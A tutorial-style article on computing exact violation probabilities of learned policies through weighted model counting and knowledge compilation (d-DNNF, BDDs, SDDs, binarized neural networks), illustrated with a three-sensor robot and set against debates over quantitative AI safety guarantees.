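# Exact probabilities of unsafe behaviour in learned policies, computed by knowledge compilation

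## What is being measured when a learned policy is given a probability of being unsafe?

A policy is a function that maps an observation, or a fuller description of the current state, to an action. A robot might use one to choose when to brake, and a collision-avoidance system might use one to tell pilots which way to turn. A learned policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour comes from training instead of an engineer's rules. A safety property is a condition on inputs and actions, or on whole runs of the system, that the policy must satisfy. The violation probability is the probability that the policy fails to satisfy it, under a stated distribution of inputs or model of the environment.

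Many methods only approximate this probability. Knowledge compilation can compute it exactly by translating the policy and the property once into a logical circuit on which adding up probabilities takes little computation. The term "probability of being unsafe" needs defining first, because it is used for two different quantities. A figure for either may be based on a proof or on a handful of trials.

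### A robot with three sensors

For example, a robot with three obstacle sensors drives along a corridor. Each sensor either fires or stays silent, so an observation consists of three binary values. The policy is a majority vote, so the robot stops if at least two sensors fire and otherwise drives on. A single artificial neuron can compute this vote by adding the three values and checking whether the sum is at least 2, so the policy counts as a very small neural network. The safety property is that the robot must stop whenever an obstacle is in its way.

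Determining a probability also requires an environment model, which describes how observations arise and, over longer stretches, how the robot's actions change what comes next. In the model here, when an obstacle is present, the three sensors fire independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the probability of each of the eight possible combinations is the product of three numbers.

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Probability | Action |
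|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | silent | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 | drives on |
| fires | silent | silent | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 | drives on |
| silent | fires | silent | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.024 | drives on |
| silent | silent | fires | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014 | drives on |
| fires | fires | silent | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 | stops |
| fires | silent | fires | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126 | stops |
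| silent | fires | fires | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 | stops |
| fires | fires | fires | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 | stops |

The four rows in which the robot drives on add up to 0.098, which is the exact violation probability for this model.

The figure of 0.098 assumes that an obstacle is present. If only one decision in fifty involves an obstacle, the chance that a randomly chosen decision is unsafe falls to 0.02 × 0.098, or about 0.002. The figure also depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose instead that a single disturbance, such as fog, silences the sensors one by one as it thickens, starting with the weakest. Each sensor can still fire at its stated rate of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, but the robot now fails whenever the fog is thick enough to silence both the second and third sensors. This happens with probability 0.2, about double the original risk.

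### One decision and a whole run

The 0.098 applies to one decision, but people who deploy a robot mostly care whether it will hit anything during a shift. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides verification methods for such policies, which are trained by trial and reward, into two groups that match this distinction. Step-wise methods consider a single evaluation of the policy f. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, they check whether f(x) is in Y for x in X. Multi-step methods consider trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and check whether any state in the sequence belongs to an unsafe set.

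Each question has a probabilistic version. For a single decision, it is the probability that f(x) lies in Y when x is drawn from a stated distribution. For a run, it is the probability that some state sₜ, up to a horizon T, is unsafe when the environment model generates the states in response to the policy's actions. The input distribution is assumed in the first calculation but depends partly on the policy in the second, since a robot that stays close to a wall will observe the wall more often. Either probability can be the larger. A robot that misses a distant obstacle once may detect it at the next reading, so an unsafe decision need not lead to an unsafe state. According to the survey, a policy that is locally robust at every step can still fail over a long horizon because small errors compound.

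Suppose the robot meets ten obstacles in a shift, and the shift counts as unsafe if the robot fails to stop for any of them. If the sensor readings at different obstacles are independent, the probability of an unsafe shift is 1 − 0.902¹⁰, or about 0.64. If the sensors give the same readings every time, the robot fails at all ten obstacles or at none, and the probability stays at 0.098. Under other patterns of dependence, it can be as high as 0.98. The per-decision probability is compatible with all of these, so converting it into a probability for the whole run requires a model of how one step leads to the next. This is usually a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one.

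Language models raise the same issue, with tokens (fragments of text) in place of movements. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) considers the probability that a model produces a harmful response to one fixed prompt when it picks each token at random from a distribution it has computed. Each response is a run, and, as is typical of safety properties of runs, once a partial response is harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too. Earlier work cited in the paper drew prompts at random from a dataset, so it measured the effect of a different source of chance. Both lines of work report a "probability of harmful output", so readers need to know what was random in each before comparing the figures.

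### What a yes-or-no verifier leaves open

Most tools for checking neural networks return a yes-or-no answer rather than a probability. A user supplies the network N, a precondition P that describes the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q that describes the bad outputs. The tool returns SAT (satisfiable) if some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)), usually with that input as a counterexample, and UNSAT if no input does.

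An UNSAT answer means that the probability of an unsafe decision is zero for every distribution that stays within P, so there is no need to know which distribution is the right one. A SAT answer does not measure how probable an unsafe decision is. For the robot, a verifier would return SAT and perhaps the case in which only the first sensor fires. It would return the same answer if every sensor worked 999 times in a thousand. It would also return SAT for a more cautious policy that stops when any sensor fires, although that policy fails only when all three are silent, with probability 0.006, about a sixteenth of the original risk. With real-valued inputs, a SAT answer does not even establish that the probability is above zero, because a single bad point among infinitely many can have probability zero. It also does not show whether a run that starts in an ordinary state would ever reach the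 bad input.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, start from this complaint and propose counting the violating inputs instead of just detecting one. Their violation rate is the fraction of inputs satisfying P that lead to a bad output. Their worked example is a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 input pairs violate the property, a rate of 87.7 per cent. They treat the rate as the probability of a violation, which is correct if all inputs are equally likely. For the robot, four of the eight observations are bad, so the violation rate is 0.5, five times the true probability under the sensor model. Getting the true probability requires a count that gives each case its own weight, as weighted model counting does.

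### Four kinds of answer

Whichever of the two probabilities is at stake, a figure for it can have four kinds of standing.

An exact value equals the true probability for the given model, with no sampling error and no gap between bounds. It can be compared with any threshold, or used to rank two policies whose risks differ only in the fourth decimal place. If the model is wrong, though, the exact value may still be wrong for the real system.

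Sound bounds are two numbers between which the true probability provably lies. Suppose an analyst has worked through only four rows of the robot's table. Two are unsafe (all silent, only sensor 1 fires) and have a total probability of 0.060. The other two are safe (all fire, only sensor 3 silent) and have a total of 0.720. The violation probability must then lie between 0.060 and 1 − 0.720 = 0.280. An inspector can approve the robot if the limit is 0.3 and reject it if the limit is 0.05, but if the limit is 0.1, the analyst has to work through more rows before the inspector can decide.

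A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee comes from random trials. For example, an estimate might be guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the truth with 99 per cent confidence. That confidence applies to the procedure, so up to one such experiment in a hundred may miss the truth by more than 0.01, and its output will look like the others. The guarantee also requires the trials to come from the distribution in the claim.

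A plain estimate is a frequency reported without any measure of its error. It can suggest where to look, and repeated failures are evidence of a problem, but a low estimate does not justify concluding that the risk is low. Twenty trials of the robot will produce no failures with probability 0.902²⁰, roughly 0.13, so about one tester in eight would report a violation probability of zero.

All four appear in the language-model work. Expanding the complete tree of possible responses and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones would give the exact value, but the tree is far too large. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search part of it. They know the probability of each harmful response they find, so the partial sum is a sound lower bound, even though the heuristic that guides the search has no guarantees. For comparison, they also draw random responses and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval,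 a standard confidence interval for frequencies. Statisticians call this interval "exact" because its confidence level holds at every sample size, but the probability itself remains unknown, and the interval is a PAC guarantee in the sense used here. In one of their examples, no sampled response was harmful and the interval's lower end was zero. The earlier studies they criticise gave plain estimates. In this work, a response counts as harmful if the chosen judge labels it so, and that judge may itself be a neural network, so even the sound bound is sound only relative to the judge.

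### Who asks for such numbers

Some of the demand comes from engineers. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues want counts of the inputs that violate a safety requirement, to choose the safest of several trained networks, and a list of those inputs, so that a protective layer can block the resulting actions. Safety researchers have proposed using per-decision probabilities to filter the actions of AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail in which a separate system that does not itself act estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action violates any plausible reading of the safety specification, and rejects the action if it looks unsafe.

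The most ambitious request is in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to supply quantitative guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants already do. Their historical comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Their proposed architecture has a world model (the environment model of the robot example, on a much larger scale), a safety specification and a verifier that produces a guarantee about the system relative to both. They grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check.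 An exact violation probability meets the level 9 standard because it is the tightest possible upper bound.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply what the proposal requires. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that networks of even a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools, and that using a world model leaves someone still having to show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson makes the same point about models in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and expects guarantees over short periods at best. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being precise. It may be certain that a temperature will stay below 50 even if nobody can say what the temperature will be, and a monitor can hand control to a cautious backup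 when observations stray from the model. Since then, mostly the politics and the timing have changed. Dalrymple had been running a programme based on these ideas at ARIA, a British research-funding agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records that he dropped its machine-learning arm in November 2025 because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. By May 2026, in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considered timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" less likely. The programme still wants to be able to express upper bounds on the probability of harm as specifications. In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple still calls the approach technically feasible for narrow uses whose specifications people can audit, but too late and politically unworkable as the main defence against dangerous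 AI.

For small policies, the objection about size can be tested by measurement. The objection about world models applies at every scale, and the fog example shows how much it can matter even with three sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest one way to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is only about 0.37.

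### The cost of listing every case

For some systems, an exact answer is impossible, even in principle. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved that when programs may run forever, no rulebook whose verdicts rest on machine-checkable evidence can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. Limiting how long programs can run makes this possible, but any checker that is always right must then spend nearly the whole limit on at least one program. For a policy with finitely many binary inputs, the question is decidable because there are finitely many cases to check, and the only obstacle is how many there are.

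The table has 2ⁿ rows for n binary inputs, because every added sensor doubles it. At a billion rows per second, 30 inputs take about a second and 60 take some 37 years. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 binary inputs and about 10²³⁶ possible values. A run with n binary readings at each of T steps has 2ⁿᵀ possible sequences, so the three-sensor robot with its ten obstacles already has more than a billion. A better counting method cannot be relied on to help in general, because Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete. This makes it as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which no known algorithm does efficiently in every case.

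Particular cases can be much easier to compute than the worst case. In the robot's table, once sensors 1 and 2 have both fired, the third cannot change the action, so two rows merge into one with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Knowledge compilation searches the whole formula for simplifications like this, and how well it works depends on how many the policy contains.

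## How does a compiled formula give an exact probability?

When two rows of the robot's table merged into one, a single multiplication, 0.9 × 0.8, replaced two longer products and a sum. To find such savings automatically, a program needs the policy and the safety property as a logical formula. Let A, B and C be true when sensors 1, 2 and 3 fire, and write ¬A for "not A". With an obstacle present, the robot stops if (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C) is true. It breaks the safety property if at least two sensors are silent:

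(¬A AND ¬B) OR (¬A AND ¬C) OR (¬B AND ¬C)

The violation probability is the probability that this formula is true.

### Weighted model counting

A literal is a variable or its negation, and a model of a formula is an assignment of true and false to all its variables that makes the formula true. The violation formula has four models, one for each row in which the robot drives on. Weighted model counting (WMC) gives every literal l a weight w(l), multiplies the weights within each model, and adds up the results. For a formula φ,

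WMC(φ, w) = Σₘ Πₗ w(l),

where m runs over the models of φ and l over the literals in m. With w(A) = 0.9, w(¬A) = 0.1 and so on for the other sensors, the sum is 0.006 + 0.054 + 0.024 + 0.014 = 0.098.

The weights determine what the total means. If every literal has weight 1, the total is the number of models, here 4. If every literal has weight ½, the total is 0.5, the violation rate that Marzari and colleagues measure. The weights need not be probabilities. In *Knowledge Compilation and Counting*, Derkinderen (2023) gives A and ¬A the weights 0.2 and 1, gives B and ¬B the weights 0.5 and 2, and obtains 2.5 for the formula A OR ¬B. For the total to be a probability, the weights have to describe a probability distribution. One weight per literal describes independent variables, so modelling sensors that fail together requires extra variables.

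The sum in the definition has one term per model, so evaluating it directly saves no work. Rewriting the formula so that many models share the same arithmetic reduces the work.

### When OR may become addition

A formula is in negation normal form (NNF) if it combines literals (variables or their negations) using only AND and OR. Pushing each NOT inwards puts any formula in this form. For example, ¬(A AND B) becomes ¬A OR ¬B. The resulting formula can be drawn as a circuit, which is a graph with literals at the bottom and AND and OR gates above them, where a repeated part appears only once. The circuit's size is its number of connections.

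Putting the weights at the bottom of such a circuit and replacing OR by addition and AND by multiplication can give the wrong probability, because the sum may include the same row more than once. For the violation formula above, this method gives 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.11. When all three sensors are silent, all three brackets are true, so the sum includes that row's 0.006 three times. Subtracting the two extra copies gives the correct probability, 0.098. For the stopping formula, the same method gives 1.91, which is greater than 1 and so cannot be a probability.

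Determinism rules out this error. An OR gate is deterministic if no two of its inputs can be true together.

For AND gates, the problem is multiplying the probabilities of inputs that are not independent. The robot's stopping rule can also be written as (A OR B) AND (A OR C) AND (B OR C). The three brackets have probabilities 0.98, 0.97 and 0.94. Their product is about 0.894, but the true probability of stopping is 0.902. The product is wrong because the brackets have sensors in common. An AND gate is decomposable if its inputs share no variables.

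Testing the circuit on individual observations would not reveal this second error. When weights of 0 and 1 pick out a single row, the product of the three brackets is correct for each of the eight rows. Darwiche (2022) explains in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* that a circuit that returns the right value for every complete row may still return a wrong sum over rows.

The last condition is smoothness, which requires all inputs of an OR gate to mention the same variables. The formula A OR (¬A AND B) has three models, but counting with weights of 1 gives 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, because the first input, A, covers two models, one for each value of B. Multiplying the weight of A by w(B) + w(¬B), which is 2 here, gives the correct count of 3. If the two weights are probabilities that add up to 1, this factor is 1 and doesn't change the result.

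Under these conditions, the number computed at each gate is the weighted count of the subformula below it, over the variables that the subformula mentions. For a literal, this is true by definition. At a decomposable AND gate, the inputs φ and ψ share no variables, so every model of φ can be paired with every model of ψ, and each pair's weight is the product of the two weights. By the distributive law, the sum over all pairs equals WMC(φ) × WMC(ψ). At an OR gate, smoothness means that the models of both inputs assign values to the same variables, and determinism means that no model satisfies both inputs. The gate's weighted count is therefore the sum of its inputs' counts. Applying these steps from the literals upward shows that the number at the top gate is the weighted count of the whole formula.

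Each connection in the circuit needs one addition or multiplication, so the computation time is proportional to the circuit's size, regardless of how many models the circuit represents. A deterministic, decomposable circuit in negation normal form is called a d-DNNF.

### The robot as a decision diagram

Testing one variable at a time is a simple way to meet both conditions. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph of such tests that ends in true or false, here "stop" or "drive on". The robot's BDD needs four tests, which are easiest to evaluate from last to first.

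| Test | If the sensor fires | If it is silent | Probability of stopping from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 | stop | drive on | 0.7 |
| Sensor 2, after sensor 1 fired | stop | test sensor 3 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 |
| Sensor 2, after sensor 1 was silent | test sensor 3 | drive on | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56 |
| Sensor 1 | test sensor 2 (0.94) | test sensor 2 (0.56) | 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.902 |

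The violation probability is 1 − 0.902 = 0.098, in agreement with the table of eight rows.

Each test of a variable X is a small circuit of the form (X AND α) OR (¬X AND β). The OR is deterministic because X cannot be both true and false, and the ANDs are decomposable because no path tests X again. The two tests of sensor 2 lead to the same test of sensor 3, so the calculation computes that test's value only once. This sharing saves little with three sensors. For a majority vote among 99 sensors, the diagram only needs to keep track of how many have fired so far, so 2,500 tests replace a table of about 6 × 10²⁹ rows.

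### Other questions for the same circuit

Suppose a technician reports that sensor 1 is dead. Setting w(A) to 0 and w(¬A) to 1 and repeating the calculation gives a stopping probability of 0 × 0.94 + 1 × 0.56 = 0.56, so the violation probability rises to 0.44. The formula does not need to be recompiled. Salmani and Derkinderen (2026), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, describe this as the general way to enter evidence, with the observed literal given weight 1 and its negation weight 0. This gives conditional probabilities directly when the variables are independent. In general, the observed literal keeps its original weight, and the result is divided by the probability of the evidence.

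To diagnose a violation, an investigator may work backwards and ask how likely it is that sensor 1 was silent. The probability that sensor 1 is silent and the robot drives on is 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044. Dividing this by the probability of any violation gives 0.044 / 0.098, or about 0.449.

Repeating this for every sensor would take one evaluation per sensor, but Darwiche explains that two passes through the circuit are enough for all of them. The second pass goes from the top down and computes derivatives by backpropagation, the method also used to train neural networks. The robot's violation probability is w(A) × 0.06 + w(¬A) × 0.44, so its derivative with respect to w(¬A) is 0.44. Multiplying this by the weight w(¬A) = 0.1 gives the 0.044 needed for the diagnosis.

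| Sensor | Violation probability if this sensor is silent | Probability that this sensor was silent, given a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.449 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.857 |

The two columns rank the sensors in opposite orders. Losing sensor 1 raises the violation probability the most. But sensor 1 is the most reliable and is silent in fewer than half of all violations, while sensor 3 is silent in six out of seven. An engineer can compare replacements by changing the weights in the same circuit. Raising sensor 3's reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the violation probability to 0.046, whereas a perfect sensor 1 would lower it only to 0.06.

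A program can also use the circuit to find the most probable single violation. It replaces each addition with a maximum, then traces which inputs produced the final value. For the robot, the result is the row in which only sensor 1 fires, which has probability 0.054. Determinism matters here too, because if two parts of a circuit each hold a share of one row's weight, the maximum counts only one share. According to Darwiche, some early researchers overlooked this and applied the method to related circuits where it was incorrect.

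### Size against flexibility

Compilers can produce several kinds of circuit. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compared more than a dozen kinds by how small the circuits can be and which operations take polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the circuit's size. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) still calls the map the standard reference.

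Broadly, each added restriction makes more operations easy and some circuits larger. With decomposability alone, a program can quickly tell whether a formula has any model, but it cannot quickly count the models unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Few computer scientists believe this. A circuit with decomposability alone could therefore replace a yes-or-no verifier but would not yield a violation probability. Adding determinism makes counting easy. BDDs also require every OR gate to test a single variable, and the ordered version, which is what the name usually means, fixes one order of variables for all paths. The most restricted form on the map is a plain list of models, which is what the robot's table was.

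Darwiche introduced the sentential decision diagram (SDD) in 2011, after the map. Each decision in an SDD distinguishes several cases described by formulas, exactly one of which is true, instead of testing a single variable. For the robot, the first decision could concern sensors 1 and 2 together. If both fire, the robot stops. If exactly one fires, the outcome depends on sensor 3, and if neither fires, the robot drives on. The probability that it stops is 0.72 × 1 + 0.26 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.902, as before. A tree over the variables, called a vtree, determines which variables each decision may involve. If every decision concerns one variable, the SDD is a BDD.

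| | BDD | SDD | d-DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed in advance | an order of the variables | a tree over the variables | nothing |
| Exact weighted count in one pass | yes | yes | yes |
| Quick test whether two circuits are equivalent | yes | yes | no general method known |
| Quick AND or OR of two circuits | yes, if the order is the same | yes, if the tree is the same | no, unless P = NP |

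The last row matters when a violation formula has several parts. With BDDs or SDDs, an engineer can compile the policy once and join it to one safety property after another. With d-DNNF, each new combination generally has to be compiled again. Joining two BDDs or SDDs takes little computation, but the result can be much larger than either, and the circuit can still grow exponentially over a long series of joins. Darwiche and Marquis found no compiled form on their map that allows an arbitrary number of circuits to be joined by AND in polynomial time.

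More general circuits, however, can be much smaller. Darwiche's review lists functions for which SDDs are exponentially smaller than BDDs, and others for which d-DNNF circuits are exponentially smaller than SDDs. Within one kind of diagram, the order of variables can also determine whether compilation is practical. Suppose a robot has twenty pairs of sensors, and it brakes if both sensors in any pair fire. A BDD that tests the pairs one after another needs 40 tests. If it tests the first sensor of every pair before any of the second ones, it must record which of the first twenty fired, and needs about 2.1 million tests.

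Darwiche and Marquis recommend listing the operations an application needs, then choosing the form that supports them with the smallest circuits. If the application only needs the violation probability of one policy under one rule, that form is d-DNNF.

### Branch, split and reuse

Most d-DNNF compilers take their input in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses in which each clause is an OR of literals. A neural network's description is rarely in this form. The Tseitin transformation, a standard conversion, adds a variable for each intermediate result and clauses that force the variable to equal that result. Since the original inputs determine all the added variables, each original model corresponds to exactly one new model. If both literals of each added variable have weight 1, the weighted count stays the same.

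*An Improved Decision-DNNF Compiler* (Lagniez and Marquis, 2017) presents d4, a compiler that works down from the whole formula. It first runs a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a model. If there is none, d4 returns the constant false. Otherwise, it fixes all variables whose values follow immediately, for example because a clause has shrunk to a single literal. If d4 has already compiled the formula that remains, it links to the existing piece of circuit. If not, it divides the clauses into groups that share no variables, chooses a variable in each group, and compiles the group twice, once with that variable true and once with it false.

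For the robot's stopping rule, (A OR B) AND (A OR C) AND (B OR C), setting A to true satisfies the first two clauses and leaves B OR C. Setting A to false forces both B and C to be true. Branching on B in the remaining clause completes the circuit:

(A AND (B OR (¬B AND C))) OR (¬A AND B AND C)

The formula is too small to show the benefit of splitting, but a five-variable example from Derkinderen shows it. With the variables renamed, its clauses are p OR ¬q, ¬p OR ¬x OR q, r OR ¬t, and ¬r OR t OR x. Only x connects p and q to r and t. When x is true, the clauses on p and q have two models and the clause on r and t has three, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 models. When x is false, the counts are three and two, which again gives 6. The example therefore has 12 models, which the search counts without listing combinations across the two groups. With 40 variables that fall into two groups of 20, splitting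 reduces the number of cases from about a trillion to about two million.

The record of such a search is a circuit. Each branch on a variable becomes a deterministic OR, each split becomes a decomposable AND, and each reused result becomes a shared connection. Huang and Darwiche, in *The Language of Search* (2007), showed that these records are exactly the class of circuits called decision-DNNF, in which every OR gate tests one variable. The compiler doesn't have to check for determinism or decomposability, because every step produces them. A bug could still make the circuit wrong, so Capelli, Lagniez and Marquis, in *Certifying Top-Down Decision-DNNF Compilers*, modified such compilers so that a separate program can check their output.

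The choice of branching variable strongly affects the size of the compiled formula. d4 looks for a small set of variables whose removal would break the formula into parts of similar size. Searching for these sets took at least half of d4's running time on average, so d4 keeps using each set until its variables run out or many other variables have become fixed. Lagniez and Marquis tested d4 on 703 formulas, with limits of one hour and 7.6 GiB of memory per formula. It compiled 574, against 546 for the older compiler C2D and 467 for Dsharp. A version of d4 that searched for a new set at every step, without first simplifying the problem, compiled 531. The formulas came from areas such as planning, Bayesian networks and circuit design, so the results are good evidence about the compilers' strategies but weak evidence of how they would perform on neural networks.

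Other compilers work from the bottom up, turning each clause or component into a BDD or SDD and then combining these diagrams. Darwiche notes that this approach accepts more general formulas but tends to need more memory.

### Sensors that fail together

In the fog example, as the fog thickens, sensor 3 stops firing first, then sensor 2, and finally sensor 1. Sensor 2 can therefore fire only if sensor 1 does, in which case it fires with probability 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. Likewise, sensor 3 can fire only if sensor 2 does, in which case it fires with probability 0.7/0.8 = 7/8. This description is a Bayesian network, a model that gives each variable a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it directly depends on. The probability of a complete row is the product of one entry from each table.

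*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes how to reduce questions about such networks to weighted model counting. One common encoding adds a variable for each table entry, with clauses that make the variable true exactly when that entry applies. The variable's weight is the entry if it is true and 1 if it is false, while A, B and C have weight 1. In the row where sensors 1 and 2 fire and sensor 3 is silent, the variables for the entries 0.9, 8/9 and 1/8 are true, and the row's weight is their product, 0.1. Joining these clauses to the violation formula by AND leaves two rows with positive weight, one where only sensor 1 fires and one where all are silent. Each has weight 0.1, so the total is 0.2, the violation probability found earlier for fog.

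Extra variables usually make a formula harder to compile, but dependence between variables can also rule out cases. Here, the zero entries become two rules, "sensor 2 does not fire unless sensor 1 does" and "sensor 3 does not fire unless sensor 2 does", which eliminate half of the eight rows. According to Darwiche, methods based on this reduction are among the best for networks with many probabilities of 0 or 1. They also do well when some variables become independent only in certain circumstances.

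For a single hidden cause, an analyst could leave the policy's circuit unchanged, evaluate it once for each of the four fog levels in the example, and average the results. Thirty separate causes that are each present or absent would require about a billion evaluations, so it is worth trying to compile the causes together with the policy.

### Where the difficulty goes

Marzari and colleagues showed that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions when any proposed solution is quick to check. NP contains the corresponding problems of deciding whether any solution exists. Checking one row of the robot's table is quick, so counting the violating rows belongs to #P. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and every other problem in #P can be efficiently translated into it. The classic example is counting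 the models of a formula. A method that counted the models of every formula in polynomial time would prove P = NP, because the count also shows whether a formula has any models.

The one-pass calculation does not contradict this, because it starts from a d-DNNF. If a compiler could turn every formula into a d-DNNF in polynomial time, compiling and then counting would solve a #P-complete problem in polynomial time. Compilation is therefore #P-hard, as Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) point out in *KLAY*. Every formula has an equivalent d-DNNF, but in the worst case it is exponentially larger than the formula, so a calculation that takes time linear in the size of the d-DNNF can take time exponential in the size of the formula.

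For some functions, no compiler can avoid that growth. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang, 2025) cites systems of linear equations over binary variables, where each equation requires an even or an odd number of certain variables to be true. Gaussian elimination counts the solutions quickly, but every d-DNNF circuit for some of these systems is exponentially large. A failed compilation therefore doesn't prove that the probability is hard to compute, since d-DNNF may just be the wrong form for the problem.

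Some formulas are guaranteed to compile efficiently. The guarantee depends on the graph that connects each clause to the variables it contains, and on its treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. An earlier result showed that a CNF formula can be compiled in time that is exponential only in the treewidth and polynomial in everything else. De Colnet and colleagues extend this result to further kinds of constraint, including parity conditions and requirements that a small fixed number of variables be true. A formula with thousands of variables may therefore be easy to compile if its parts are loosely connected, while a much smaller one in which everything interacts may be infeasible to compile.

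A formula has to be compiled only once, and the resulting circuit can be reused whenever the probabilities change. In the applications that Maene and colleagues consider, a neural network supplies new probabilities at every training step, and the program evaluates the same circuit thousands of times. A robot's operator could likewise update the violation probability whenever a sensor is recalibrated. Storing the circuit has no such benefit if the operator needs the probability only once.

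The main obstacle is still the time and memory needed to compile the formula. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that large practical formulas often need more of either than one machine can provide. Its compiler, dkc, divides a formula into cases that cannot be true together and distributes them across many machines. Each machine keeps the circuits it has built and, when asked for a count, sends back only a number. Because the cases do not overlap, adding these numbers gives the exact total, even if the whole circuit would not fit in any one machine's memory.

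## How is a binarized neural network turned into a tractable circuit?

A compiler takes a logical formula as input, but a trained neural network is stored as a numerical weight for each connection and a threshold for each neuron. If every signal takes only two values, each neuron can be written as a logical formula, and these formulas can be combined into one for the whole network. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) used this idea to build a compiler in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, and tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits.

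### A neuron as a logical formula

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With a step activation, it outputs 1 (it "fires") if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are also 0 or 1, the neuron assigns true or false to every row of a truth table, as a formula does, even though the weights can be any real numbers. Shi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires if 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. The table compares it with a simpler neuron that fires if A + B − C ≥ 1.

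| A | B | C | 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C | A + B − C | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |

The weights differ, but the function is the same. If C is 0, either A or B is enough to make the neuron fire, and if C is 1, it needs both:

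(¬C AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND A AND B)

The neuron A + B − C ≥ 1 is the robot's two-out-of-three vote with one sensor inverted, because substituting D = 1 − C gives A + B + D ≥ 2. If the robot's third sensor is wired backwards, so that it signals when the way looks clear, this neuron still makes the same decision as the original vote. With an obstacle present, C is then true with probability 0.3, and the formula gives 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.902, the same stopping probability as before. The decision diagram has the same four tests, but the two branches of the last test are swapped.

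In many binarized networks the weights are also restricted to −1 and 1, and the signals are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, describes the usual building block. It computes the weighted sum, rescales and shifts it (batch normalization, which makes training more stable), and outputs the sign of the result. The rescaling and shift only move the threshold and, if the scale is negative, reverse the inequality. Each product of a weight and an input is 1 if the two agree and −1 if they don't, so the neuron outputs 1 when enough inputs agree with their weights (or, after a reversal, when few enough do). Its diagram only has to count agreements, as in the vote among 99 sensors, and needs at most (n + 1)²/4 tests for n inputs.

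### The size of one neuron's diagram

With arbitrary real weights, the running sum after k inputs can have 2ᵏ different values, and a diagram that kept them all separate would be as large as the truth table. Chan and Darwiche, in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2003), found a way to merge many of these values for naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a number for each piece of evidence and compare the total with a threshold. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, points out that a neuron with a step activation is the same sort of linear classifier, so the algorithm also works for neurons.

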